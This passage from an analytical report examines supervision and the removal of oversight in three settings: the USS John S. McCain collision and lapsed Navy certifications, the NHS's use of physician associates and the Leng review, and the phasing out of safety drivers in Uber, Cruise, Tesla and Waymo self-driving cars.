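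The McCain was entering the busy approach to Singapore before dawn. The captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to steer and control the speed at the same time, and ordered a second sailor to take over the speed control. While dividing the work, the crew accidentally transferred the steering to the second sailor's console as well. The helmsman wrongly announced that the steering had failed. When the captain ordered the ship to slow down, the second sailor slowed only one of the two propellers, without realising that the controls were no longer linked. The ship swung left into the path of a tanker.

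That second sailor was one of three on the bridge who were on loan from the cruiser USS Antietam, which was under repair. The McCain's records listed all three as qualified. The second sailor had qualified within a few weeks of arriving. The other two had qualification dates matching the day they reported aboard, and neither had requalified on the new ship. Treating them as qualified was a more direct case of premature entrustment than the ship's lapsed certificates, the oldest of which were for cruise missiles and gunfire support for forces ashore.

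A Navy spokesman told CNN that the investigation "did not specifically note lapsed certifications as a causal factor". The Navy's review blamed poor seamanship, weak teamwork and captains who failed to plan for danger, and criticised headquarters for sending out ships that were not ready. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) later found that the probable cause of the McCain accident was the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which had led to insufficient training. It blamed the Fitzgerald accident chiefly on the bridge team's failure to act early, but listed the Navy's poor oversight of scheduling, training and fatigue as a contributing factor.

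Lapsed certificates were so common on Navy ships based in Japan that finding them on a ship that crashed is weak evidence of what caused the crash. The Navy had four serious accidents at sea between January and August 2017, including the grounding of the Antietam and a collision between the US-based cruiser Lake Champlain and a fishing boat. At least five of the eight Japan-based ships with lapsed seamanship certificates had no such accident, and the Antietam had a current seamanship certificate when it ran aground.

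All four ships also held current navigation certificates, so their crews had formally passed the check most relevant to these accidents. But the test was too easy. It did not cover keeping track of other vessels or handling emergencies on the bridge, and assessors relied heavily on checklists. In their comments on most of the Fitzgerald's exercises in February 2017, they noted poor communication between the bridge and other stations, but their summary did not mention the pattern. Three of the four ships had recently come out of major maintenance with shortened navigation checks. Destroyers based at Yokosuka had their initial safety check and final navigation test on the same trip, with the crew's training squeezed in between.

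The lapsed surface warfare certificates may have mattered more. On all four ships, they were nine to seventeen months out of date. The more advanced surface warfare exercises need the bridge and the combat information center to work together, which the navigation test did not examine. Renewing that certificate might have exposed the Fitzgerald's main weakness. It would probably have helped the McCain less, because even the Navy's shore simulators could not reproduce a problem with a ship's particular steering and throttle controls.

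### After 2017

In its review, the Navy ordered all existing waivers for Japan-based ships cancelled until inspectors had assessed whether each ship was ready for sea. Richardson said the commander of the Pacific Fleet would now have to approve every waiver, according to Professional Mariner. The Navy also created a new command, Naval Surface Group Western Pacific, to maintain, train and certify the ships in Japan. It announced the command in April 2018, two months after announcing a council to oversee the reforms, according to its *Special Report Surface Force Readiness Reforms*.

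These changes gave someone other than the Seventh Fleet responsibility for readiness and made waivers harder to get. The decision stayed within the Navy, and the Pacific Fleet's commander also has missions to fill. Still, the commanders of the Pacific and Atlantic-based fleets later told Congress that they had stopped deployments of ships that were not ready, even though the Navy was about 6,200 sailors short at sea, as Defense Daily's *Navy Officials Say Service Is 6,200 Sailors Short For At-Sea Billets* reported. The GAO also found significant progress in training crews to the required standard before deployment.

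Individual officers also got more training. According to GAO's *Navy Readiness* report on ship-driving, the Navy planned to triple the hours of initial training by 2021. Inspectors who spot-checked officers after the collisions had concerns about the skills of more than 80% of them. The GAO criticised the Navy for not giving captains standard criteria to decide who was ready to take charge of a watch, and the Navy has since issued some. By March 2022 it had also introduced ten checks of ship-driving skills over an officer's career. Senior officials thought it could take 16 years or more to find out whether the new training produces better captains.

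The Navy has made less progress on crewing and fatigue. The GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2021) found that ships were on average 8% short of the enlisted crew they needed in October 2016 and 15% short in September 2020. In its survey, only 14% of officers had slept seven hours or more a day on their latest deployment, and 67% had slept five or less. A tired officer on watch is likely to catch fewer problems, however good the training. GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2023) cites a Navy assessment that put average sleep in the surface fleet at 5.25 hours. In late 2023 the Navy was still short of nearly 14,000 enlisted sailors on its carriers, surface ships and attack submarines, according to Navy Times.

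Maurer told the Senate in March 2026 that shortages still made it hard for sailors to keep up with maintenance (*Military Readiness*, 2026). By September 2027, ten years after the collisions, the Navy expects to have a plan for funding and introducing a system to manage fatigue. Demand on the fleet has risen again. *The US Navy has battled operational tempo ordeals for years* (Oliverio, 2026) reported in August that the war with Iran had worsened the long-standing strain on the fleet. In September, *These Navy ships have the most sailor burnout, study finds* (Seck, 2026) described exhaustion and stress as apparently normal across the Navy.

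The Navy's crewing figures also make its ships' crews look more experienced than they are. The GAO's *Navy Readiness* (April 2024) reported that the Navy counted some junior sailors as filling posts that call for senior ones. The Navy said it would change the calculation for certain reports to Congress by September 2024, but in May 2026 the GAO was still waiting for proof that it had.

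## Physician associates in the English health service

Hospitals and general practices in England have also filled posts with people who had less training than the posts called for. Physician associates take histories, examine patients and help diagnose and treat them under a doctor's supervision, but they do not have a medical degree. Anaesthesia associates do similar work in and around operating theatres. A doctor has to pass years of exams and assessments before working with little supervision. Those requirements apply only to doctors, so employers did not need a waiver to put an associate on a doctor's shift.

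### Training and numbers

Leng (2025), in *The Leng review*, a government-commissioned inquiry into both roles, sets out how much training each profession requires:

| | Physician associate | Doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Professional course | Two years, after a science degree or experience in another health profession (or a four-year degree) | Usually a five-year degree |
| General training after the course | None required | Two-year foundation programme |
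| Training in a specialty | None required | Three to eight years |

Physician associates can move between specialties without further formal training, so an employer can use them wherever it is short of staff. Anaesthesia associates train in a hospital post while following a university course, and finish with three months' probation. Neither group may prescribe drugs or order X-rays.

The National Health Service (NHS) has employed physician associates since 2002 and anaesthesia associates since 2004. Their numbers stayed small until the health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, announced in June 2015 that general practices would get 1,000 physician associates. These are full-time equivalents:

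| | 2015 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Physician associates in general practice | Fewer than 20 | Over 2,000 (June 2024) |
| Physician associates in hospitals and other NHS trusts | About 100 | Over 1,600 (March 2025) |
| Anaesthesia associates | Fewer than 14 | 120 (March 2025) |

Much of the growth in the number of physician associates in general practice came after the Additional Roles Reimbursement Scheme began to cover them. The scheme reimburses groups of practices for employing certain kinds of staff. Until late 2024 it did not cover general practitioners (GPs), so a practice could hire an associate largely at the state's expense but had to pay for another GP itself. The number of fully trained GPs fell slightly between 2015 and 2025.

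Low pay does not obviously explain why hospitals employed physician associates, since a new associate earns more than a newly qualified doctor, although the associate costs less over a whole career. NHS England told Leng that it had introduced the role to fill gaps in the workforce, not to save money. Many consultants, the senior specialists, also valued having associates who stayed on one ward while resident doctors rotated.

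In 2023 the NHS Long Term Workforce Plan set targets of 10,000 physician associates and 2,000 anaesthesia associates by March 2037. It forecast that without action the NHS could be short of 260,000 to 360,000 staff by then. Yet many doctors could not get the training posts they wanted. In 2024 there were 49,904 applications for 9,331 specialty training posts, including 3,522 for 542 places in anaesthesia. Some doctors apply for more than one specialty, so there were fewer applicants than applications, but a lack of training places clearly caused part of the shortage of senior doctors. The plan did not explicitly include more training places for anaesthetists, although in 2022 their royal college, which sets standards for the specialty, had predicted a shortage of 11,000 by 2040. Leng now thinks that shortage is unlikely, and many anaesthetists doubt that the NHS needs more associates.

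### Two decades without a defined scope

For more than twenty years, nobody decided nationally which tasks an associate could do, so each employer could largely decide for itself. The health department published a list of competencies in 2006, and a voluntary register opened in 2011. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors, began to regulate associates only in December 2024, and registration becomes compulsory in December 2026.

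Leng describes the early years as fairly smooth, with doctors apparently content. The pandemic and later strikes left gaps in medical rotas, and some hospitals filled them by moving physician associates into new kinds of work with little planning. Then the workforce plan promised thousands more physician associates. Resident doctors objected on safety grounds. They were also losing chances to learn procedures and competing for scarce training posts, so, like the American pilots' union, they had an interest of their own in keeping a close watch.

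Several deaths brought the dispute to public attention. Relatives told Leng that the patients had not understood they were seeing someone other than a doctor, and that the families would have sought further help if they had known. Patients who doubt a diagnosis can ask for a second opinion, but they are less likely to do so if they think a doctor made it.

Families, journalists and the doctors' union, the British Medical Association (BMA), drew attention to the problem. National safety data did little to prompt the review, because the NHS designed its incident reporting to find faults in systems and did not routinely record which staff group was involved. By autumn 2024 people were regularly calling the debate "toxic", and in November the new health secretary, Wes Streeting, asked Gillian Leng to investigate.

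### What Leng found about supervision

Leng's team assessed 608 studies, audits and other records, and kept 24 as core evidence on safety and effectiveness. They also examined coroners' reports and hospital data on "never events" (serious errors that proper precautions should prevent). They visited hospitals and practices, and met patients and bereaved families. Their survey drew 8,558 responses, 6,864 about physician associates and 1,694 about anaesthesia associates.

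Leng concluded that employers had sometimes used associates, mostly physician associates, to fill posts designed for doctors. She thought they probably did this for practical reasons, relying on doctors to supply the missing expertise when needed. She argued that if much of a doctor's job did not require a doctor, the NHS should have redesigned the job instead of putting a less qualified person in the same post.

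Leng also found no sign that the NHS had trained doctors to supervise associates or set aside time for it. Associates in general practice typically get 15 minutes per patient and GPs get 10, so an associate sees four patients an hour. If a GP spends five minutes checking each patient, that takes 20 minutes, in which the GP could have seen two patients, so the practice gains only two appointments an hour. If each check takes ten minutes, the practice gains none. Practices therefore gain more appointments when GPs spend less time checking. Leng found no studies that measured whether physician associates had improved patients' access to care, although this was a main reason for hiring them.

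One study she cites found that senior doctors were less likely to review associates' treatment plans than those of doctors in their second year after medical school. The associates may have had simpler patients or more experience, but their shorter training did not lead to closer supervision.

The survey showed how far apart the two professions were. This table gives the share of each group who thought a task was appropriate for physician associates, either now or in the future:

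| Task | Associates, general practice | Doctors, general practice | Associates, hospital | Doctors, hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a medical history | 100% | 51% | 98% | 37% |
| Diagnosing illness | 98% | 29% | 94% | 14% |
| Developing a treatment plan | 98% | 29% | 97% | 14% |
| Prescribing | 50% | 15% | 44% | 8% |

Nine in ten physician associates were very or extremely confident in the supervision they received, compared with a third of consultants and 7% of resident doctors. Both associates and doctors had strong reasons to respond and to answer as they did, so these percentages are not a good measure of what associates can safely do. Only 45% of those currently supervising associates were that confident in the supervision, and their answers are more informative because any who expressed doubt were criticising their own arrangements.

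Among supervisors of anaesthesia associates, the figure was 62%. Employers had planned this role more carefully. In most trusts one consultant oversees two associates, a ratio that falls within the lightest workload category in the American study of anaesthetists described earlier.

### Weak evidence and a middle course

Leng judged the evidence on safety limited, generally low in quality, and either inconclusive or mixed. None of the studies was randomised. For general practice, she found only two published studies of safety, both from before the pandemic. In one, reviewers rated associates' consultation records as appropriate more often than GPs', while the other study found associates' consultations to be of lower quality.

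A study in emergency departments found that associates' patients were no more likely to return within a week than those of second-year doctors. But the study had too few patients to detect a change smaller than 50%, and a difference that large would have been alarming. Hospital associates appeared in coroners' warnings about preventable deaths more often than expected for their share of staff, although never events (serious, preventable safety incidents) were no more common among them. All these counts were small.

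The BMA sent Leng a dossier of nearly 600 comments, including about 100 first-hand reports of safety incidents, most of which concerned wrong diagnoses. Her team read the whole dossier but left it out of the core evidence because they could not verify the reports. Doctors also told her that supervisors regularly caught associates' mistakes. If so, those mistakes do not show up in patients' outcomes, and studies of well-supervised associates provide little evidence about what happens when an associate replaces a doctor and the supervisor is busy.

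Leng found no convincing reason to abolish either role and no case for leaving them unchanged. This result was likely because she required convincing evidence of danger to abolish the roles and convincing evidence of safety to leave them unchanged, and the studies could not provide either. Her position was still reasonable, because abolition would have removed several thousand trained people from the NHS on thin evidence, and no change would have left employers free to keep filling doctors' posts with associates.

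### The new limits

Leng made 18 recommendations, and the government and NHS England accepted them the day she published them, 16 July 2025, according to the barristers' chambers 11KBW (2025). The main ones for physician associates were:

- **Title:** they become "physician assistants", the name the NHS used until 2014.
- **New patients:** they do not see "undifferentiated" patients, those whom no one has yet assessed, except under national clinical protocols. Leng had in mind adults with minor ailments.
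- **First job:** they work in hospital for at least two years before moving to general practice or a mental health trust.
- **Supervisor:** a named doctor takes overall responsibility for each of them.
- **Extra tasks:** they can earn further responsibilities, possibly including prescribing, through formal training and certification.

She also recommended leadership training for doctors and extra time for them to supervise. Safety systems should record staff groups so that the next review has better data.

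The two-year hospital requirement is a count-based gate, since it depends on time served. Leng reasoned that hospitals supervise new staff more closely than general practices do. That is probably true on average, but employers had also used associates to fill gaps in hospital medical rotas, so the rule sends the least experienced associates to where the pressure to fill those gaps still exists. In hospitals, the named supervisor and the extra time matter more than the two years.

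The restriction on new patients addresses the main danger more directly, because most of the safety concerns Leng heard were about a first diagnosis. It is also stricter than a normal gate, because without a protocol no associate can earn the right to see these patients, even one with fifteen years' experience.

Leng decided against a complete national list of permitted tasks for physician associates. Many doctors wanted one, but others told her it would be unworkable and unenforceable, and that other health professions did not have one. She proposed standard job descriptions for new associates, which leave employers more freedom later. For anaesthesia associates, she kept the limits the anaesthetists' college had already written.

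### Objections from both sides

The BMA thinks the restrictions are too weak. In a press release, it called the recommendations "limited" and demanded a complete ban on assistants seeing undifferentiated patients (BMA, 2026). Its members compete with associates for training and sometimes for posts, but they also see more of associates' work than anyone else.

United Medical Associate Professionals (UMAPs), the associates' union, thinks the restrictions are unjustified. Healthcare Management's *Union seeks judicial review over Leng Review* reported that it accused the government of failing to consult associates properly or to weigh costs against benefits. The union's supporters add that Leng did not find evidence that associates were unsafe, which is a fair point about staff who had done the work for years without complaint. But medicine normally expects candidates to show that they are ready,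 and employers had never asked associates to do so for these posts.

Employers stand to lose flexibility. General practices have tended to hire physician associates where doctors are hard to recruit. Several GPs told Leng that associates had improved access and freed them for complex cases, and some hospitals rely on associates for procedures such as lumbar punctures. If a doctor must first assess every new patient, a practice short of doctors gets much less from an associate. Employers who change or end existing jobs may also face employment tribunal claims.

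### In the courts

Both sides went to court, and so far judges have left the regulator's and the government's decisions in place. With the BMA's support, the campaign group Anaesthetists United and the parents of Emily Chesterton, who died after seeing a physician associate, challenged the GMC. The High Court ruled that the GMC had acted rationally, including in deciding not to set hard limits on associates' scope of practice, according to Healthcare Management's *High Court dismisses judicial review over regulation of PAs*.

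UMAPs brought its claim against NHS England, the health secretary and Leng in August 2025, and failed to get a temporary block on the changes. In July 2026 a High Court judge, MacDonald, refused it permission to proceed on any ground (*Notification of the Judge's decision on the application for permission*). He noted that Leng had openly acknowledged the gaps in the evidence, that UMAPs had belonged to her main stakeholder group, and that UMAPs had no evidence that she or the government had acted to appease resident doctors. UMAPs had also argued that the changes would harm underserved communities, but cited no evidence. The ruling settles less than the BMA's press release suggests, because the legal test is whether a reasonable authority could have made the decision, not whether it was the best one.

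UMAPs asked for an in-person hearing. Mr Justice Sheldon heard the application in September and reserved judgment, according to Fitness to Practise News' *High Court considers challenge to implementation of Leng Review* (2026).

### Jobs and the draft protocols

The number of associates had stopped growing before Leng reported. She attributed this to the controversy and to limits several royal colleges had issued, and noted that some associates had already lost their jobs. After the review, UMAPs said employers were dismissing associates or treating them unfairly because of it, according to Healthcare Management's *Union loses bid for temporary block on medical associate changes*.

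The NHS has been slow to put the new limits into practice. In July 2026 the BMA complained that many of the safety recommendations had still not been implemented. The BMA has an interest in saying so, but the protocols for undifferentiated patients, on which the central restriction depends, did not appear until October 2026, and then only as drafts.

Leng wrote the drafts herself. Under the proposals, assistants could see patients whom nobody had yet assessed if they worked in a consultant-led team and a doctor made the final diagnosis (Pye, 2026, *BMA criticises proposals for PAs to see some undifferentiated patients*). The BMA said the plan was "doomed to repeat the same mistakes".

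Hospital departments normally have consultants in charge already, so the first condition would exclude few posts there. The second is more useful, but how useful depends on whether the doctor examines the patient. A doctor who diagnoses from the assistant's account will miss whatever the assistant missed, as an attending on the telephone could in New York.

The consultation was still open on 4 December. The health department had approached 84 organisations and refused to tell the BMA which ones, saying it wanted to protect the integrity of the process (Pye, 2026, *PA consultation 'lacks transparency' as stakeholders remain unpublished, says BMA*).

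## Removing the safety driver from self-driving cars

Developers of self-driving cars employed people to supervise their machines long before anyone did so for coding agents, and they have always planned to remove those supervisors. A safety driver sits at the wheel, watches the road and takes over if the software makes a mistake. On ten Cate's scale this is level 2, direct supervision. A remote assistant works in an office and helps cars that are stuck, for example by telling them which lane is open. This is closer to level 3. One weakness, shared with the attending on the telephone in New York, is that the assistant usually learns of a problem only if the car requests help.

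The safety driver's wage largely decides whether the business can make money. A robotaxi with a safety driver costs as much in wages as an ordinary taxi, and the company also has to pay for sensors, computers and engineers. If an hour of staff time costs $30 (a made-up figure), supervision costs the following:

| Who watches | Cost per car per hour |
|---|---|
| Two people in the car | $60.00 |
| One person in the car | $30.00 |
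| One remote assistant for 5 cars | $6.00 |
| One remote assistant for 20 cars | $1.50 |
| One remote assistant for 40 cars | $0.75 |

Most of the saving comes from removing the driver. After that, doubling the number of cars per assistant from 20 to 40 saves only 75 cents an hour per car, so a company has much more reason to remove drivers than to assign more cars to each assistant.

### Uber's crash in Tempe

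On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road away from any crosswalk. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds:

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
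| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software switches repeatedly between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" |
| 1.2 | The software works out that the car is about to hit her, and holds off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | The car sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer away |

Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road. Uber had also not designed the software to account for pedestrians away from crosswalks, although its operators routinely encountered them and trained for them with motorised dummies.

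Two kinds of automatic braking could have helped. Uber had switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking because its radar and Uber's might interfere with each other. Volvo's simulations suggested that this system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. Uber's own software could also brake, but it waited one second after detecting an emergency, because a false alarm could make the car brake violently for no reason. It then braked hard only if this could still prevent the collision, not merely to reduce the force of an impact. Uber therefore relied mainly on the operator in an emergency, but the car did not alert her when the one-second wait began.

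The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The operator had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber had rewarded her for her performance in the previous quarter.

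The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's inattention. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and failure to guard against their complacency, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

Uber could have caught the operator earlier. A camera in each car faced the driver's seat, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. The Tempe centre had 16 supervisors for 254 operators, or about one for every 16. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its ban on phones. Its rules called for dismissal, but it fired nine and retrained the other nine.

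Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car carried two operators. One watched the road, and the other noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then introduced a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to the person at the wheel. It told the NTSB that the change let it run more test cars. The NTSB concluded that the change removed a safeguard and gave more work to the remaining operator, who now had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

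Uber's decisions to switch off Volvo's automatic braking, delay its own and remove the second operator each made sense in isolation. But each reduced the safety margin that the others relied on, as in Rasmussen's account of the Zeebrugge ferry accident. Together, they made safety depend almost entirely on one operator's attention, although research had consistently found that people are very poor at watching for rare machine failures.

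The same research found that people detect fewer failures as the machine becomes more reliable. In the model from the first section, this means that *c*, the catch rate, falls along with *p*, the chance of a dangerous error. If better software cuts *p* to a tenth and boredom lowers *c* from 0.5 to 0.2, supervision prevents a twenty-fifth of the loss it prevented before. The car is still much safer overall, but the safety driver looks like a waste of money well before anyone has shown that the software can drive safely without one.

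Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two operators per car, a camera system that raised an alert when the driver looked away for several seconds, and a top speed of 25 mph. Prosecutors did not charge the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

### Mileage, deadlines and the chief executive's ride

None of the NTSB's findings mentions a deadline. The evidence for one comes from journalists, who relied mostly on leaked documents and on current and former employees.

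Morris (2018), in *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash*, cites a New York Times report that Uber planned to launch a self-driving service in Arizona by December 2018 and cut the second operator despite some employees' safety concerns. Uber was losing enormous sums, and self-driving cars were supposed to end the losses by eliminating drivers' pay. According to Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars*, the cut doubled the miles a pair of drivers could log. A software engineer compared using the tablet to looking at a phone 10 to 15% of the time.

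The cars' performance does not explain the cut. Business Insider reported that in the months before the crash, Uber was struggling to reach its target of 13 miles between operator interventions and was far behind its competitors. Uber objected that this figure does not measure the safety of testing. That is partly true, because an operator may intervene for comfort or out of caution, but cars that needed help every few miles gave Uber little reason to reduce supervision.

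A more serious allegation is that Uber turned off emergency braking partly to impress its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, who was due to ride in a car around April. Matousek and Bort cite employees and documents that suggest this in *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term*. The NTSB recorded only the technical reasons Uber gave. Both accounts may be true, since braking for false alarms makes the ride jerky, but the evidence for the alleged motive comes from unnamed insiders and documents that the public has not seen.

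Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in test operations, emailed a warning to the unit's head and other executives and lawyers. Efrati made the email public in *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster*. Miller wrote that a car had been damaged "nearly every other day in February" and that Uber rarely dismissed operators for repeated infractions (Corbett, 2018, *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*). The retraining of the nine phone users supports his claim about dismissals. He also thought several operators lacked proper training, but the NTSB ruled out the Tempe operator's experience and knowledge of the system as factors in the crash.

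Two former Uber operators described shifts of eight to ten hours on the same loops to CityLab (2018), with one scheduled half-hour break. One of them, Ryan Kelley, said managers pressed him to cover distance and skip breaks. Uber replied that operators could rest whenever they needed to. Uber had dismissed both men for safety infractions, in one case for using a phone, so they had reasons to blame the working conditions. But they also said the Tempe operator deserved much of the blame, which makes their account more believable.

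Uber said that the second operator, who sat in the passenger seat, only took notes and had never been responsible for safety. Kelley said that the second operator also watched the pavements and kept the driver alert. A company that judges a job by its official description can easily miss such contributions when it decides which jobs to cut.

### California's permits

Uber had first tried to test its self-driving cars in San Francisco in December 2016 without applying for a permit. After the cars ran red lights, California stopped the tests and Uber moved the cars to Arizona, which did not require a permit.

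California had regulated testing since 2014, and in April 2018 it extended the rules to cars with nobody inside. A company now needs a series of permits from two agencies, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates taxi-like services:

| Permission | Agency | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | DMV | Trained operators, earlier tests in controlled conditions, reports of crashes |
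| Testing without one | DMV | Continuous remote monitoring, extensive earlier tests in conditions like those on the chosen roads |
| Public use | DMV | Test results, and the company's certification that the cars are safe for the roads and conditions it has chosen |
| Charging passengers for driverless rides | CPUC | The DMV's permit, a passenger safety plan, regular data |

The DMV uses its judgment in granting these permits, but it relies heavily on evidence from the company applying. It can ask questions and demand more documents, but it does not give the software a driving test like the one every new human driver takes. By January 2019 it had issued 62 permits for testing with a driver, one for testing without a driver (to Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet) and none for public use, according to the NTSB.

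One of the data requirements may even have done harm. Companies had to report each year how often their software disengaged or the safety driver took over. The NTSB noted the criticism that a company can improve this number by making its software slower to hand over control, which is the opposite of what a regulator wants.

### Cruise

In June 2022, Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), became the first company to charge San Francisco passengers for driverless rides, though only at night and in part of the city. GM wanted $1 billion in revenue from Cruise by 2025. On 10 August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission voted 3 to 1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides across the city at any hour. The city's fire and transport officials had objected, partly because stalled cars had obstructed fire engines. A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and Cruise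 halved its fleet at the request of the California Department of Motor Vehicles.

On 2 October a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. A safety driver might not have avoided hitting her, but would probably have known not to drive on.

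The DMV said Cruise had shown it a video ending at the car's first stop, and that the DMV had learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted it had played the whole video. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate later found that staff had tried to play all of it to officials, in some meetings over a poor connection, and had not mentioned the dragging aloud. On 24 October the DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits, citing danger to the public and misrepresentation, and the CPUC suspended the permit it had issued to Cruise.

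Cruise later paid about $2.1 million in fines to federal authorities and the CPUC. GM, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the company's robotaxis in December 2024. Cruise had other problems, including high costs, but losing the permits hurt it far more than the fines did, just as the suspension of transplants hurt Mount Sinai far more than fines did.

Cruise had passed every stage of the permit process before it was ready, and the CPUC had expanded its service less than two months before the collision. But because Cruise needed permission to operate, the DMV could stop it within about three weeks of the collision without proving a crime or winning a lawsuit.

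### States without a ladder, and Tesla

When the NTSB reported in 2019, Arizona had still not added any requirements for testing with an operator inside, and 21 states had no rules on testing. Pennsylvania had a voluntary process that called for either a second operator or extra training for a single one in tests above 25 mph. All six developers testing there had applied, and none was approved without first supplying more information. They valued the state's approval, but a company in a hurry could have ignored the process.

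When Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, Texas required no state permit and had barred cities from making their own rules since 2017. Tesla put an employee, whom it called a safety monitor, in the front passenger seat. In January 2026 it began offering some rides without one. In California, where Tesla then had only a DMV permit for testing with a driver, its Bay Area service still had a person at the wheel. A 2025 Texas law has since introduced a state authorisation, which depends largely on a company's own statements about its cars.

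Tesla was removing its supervisors in Texas while keeping them in California. San Francisco may be harder to drive in than Austin, but the states' permit requirements are the simpler explanation. It is much harder to judge whether Tesla removed the monitors too soon, because no one outside the company had set a standard that the cars had to meet first, and Tesla asked the federal regulator to keep its descriptions of the early Austin crashes confidential.

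### How many cars each remote assistant covers

Companies rarely publish how many driverless cars they have per remote assistant. Cruise said in November 2023 that it had one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, and that each car was getting help 2 to 4% of the time. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. That is roughly 43 cars per assistant, or fewer if some of the cars were parked.

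By Cruise's figures, an assistant with 15 cars that each need help 2% of the time is busy for 30% of a shift. With 20 cars at 4%, the assistant is busy for 80% of it, and cars will often have to wait. The staff saving was also smaller than the ratio of cars to assistants suggests. The New York Times reported that Cruise employed about 1.5 operations workers per car, counting everyone who kept the fleet running.

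An average does not show the worst moments, when many cars need help at once. In December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could cross such junctions, but sometimes requested confirmation from an assistant first. The requests piled up, and cars blocked junctions while they waited. The anaesthetists in the earlier study could face a similar problem with three or four operations, and a Waymo assistant has ten times as many cars. The comparison is imperfect, because a stationary car is usually safer than an unattended patient. But stopping does not help much if the car is blocking a fire engine, and an assistant cannot help when a car does not detect its own mistake.

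California's 2018 rules required remote monitoring but set no maximum number of cars per person.

### Waymo's record and the freeway ban

Waymo now has enough driverless miles for a meaningful comparison with human drivers. Waymo's own analysis covers more than 270 million miles through June 2026 and finds 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) puts the difference at 841 crashes. Together, these figures imply that Waymo had about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025. *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (Carscoops, 2026) reports a 95% reduction in serious crashes.

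Waymo has an interest in the result, but independent researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, also found a large difference. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reported that over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. Austin did not fit this pattern, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, objects that data on driverless crashes are much harder to sort through than data on human ones. This is a reason to doubt the exact percentage, but only very large errors in matching the data could remove a threefold difference.

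Waymo's record provides less evidence about deaths. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had only about three fatal crashes over the distance Waymo has driven. The record also provides little evidence about freeways, because Waymo began offering the public freeway rides only in November 2025.

California's latest intervention came on 11 November 2026, when the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that three of the company's cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. Another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. The DMV said the cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier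 corrective actions and restrictions, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo replied that the incidents on Route 101 had caused no collisions or injuries.

*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reported that the California DMV's restriction covers both the public-use permit and the driverless testing permit, so Waymo cannot relabel its freeway trips as tests. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too. Freeways had been open to its cars in five areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Safety problems had now halted Waymo's freeway rides in California twice in 2026, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo still provided more than half a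 million rides a week on city streets.

A car can be excellent on city streets and still unready for road works at 65 mph, so the good crash record is compatible with the ban. The DMV also did not have to wait for a car to hit a road worker, which is when the problem would first have appeared in crash statistics.

### Did the permits slow deployment or improve it?

The rules probably did both, though the evidence for delay is stronger. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020 but could not charge for them in San Francisco until August 2023. Hills, fog and heavy traffic explain some of the gap, and Cruise's paid night service started 14 months before Waymo's, so the rules did not cause all of it. If Waymo's cars were already much safer than human drivers in those years, the delay also allowed some injuries that the cars would have prevented, though few while the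 fleet was small.

It is harder to show that the permits made the cars safer. Waymo built much of its record in Arizona, which demanded far less, so a careful company evidently does not need California's permits to operate well. The permits matter more for companies that are less careful or short of money. Through them, California kept a person at the wheel of Tesla's cars in the Bay Area, removed Cruise, and took Waymo off the freeways within a week of the construction incident. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after Herzberg's death, but the state had not asked beforehand for a safety plan, which might have revealed the single operator and disabled brakes.

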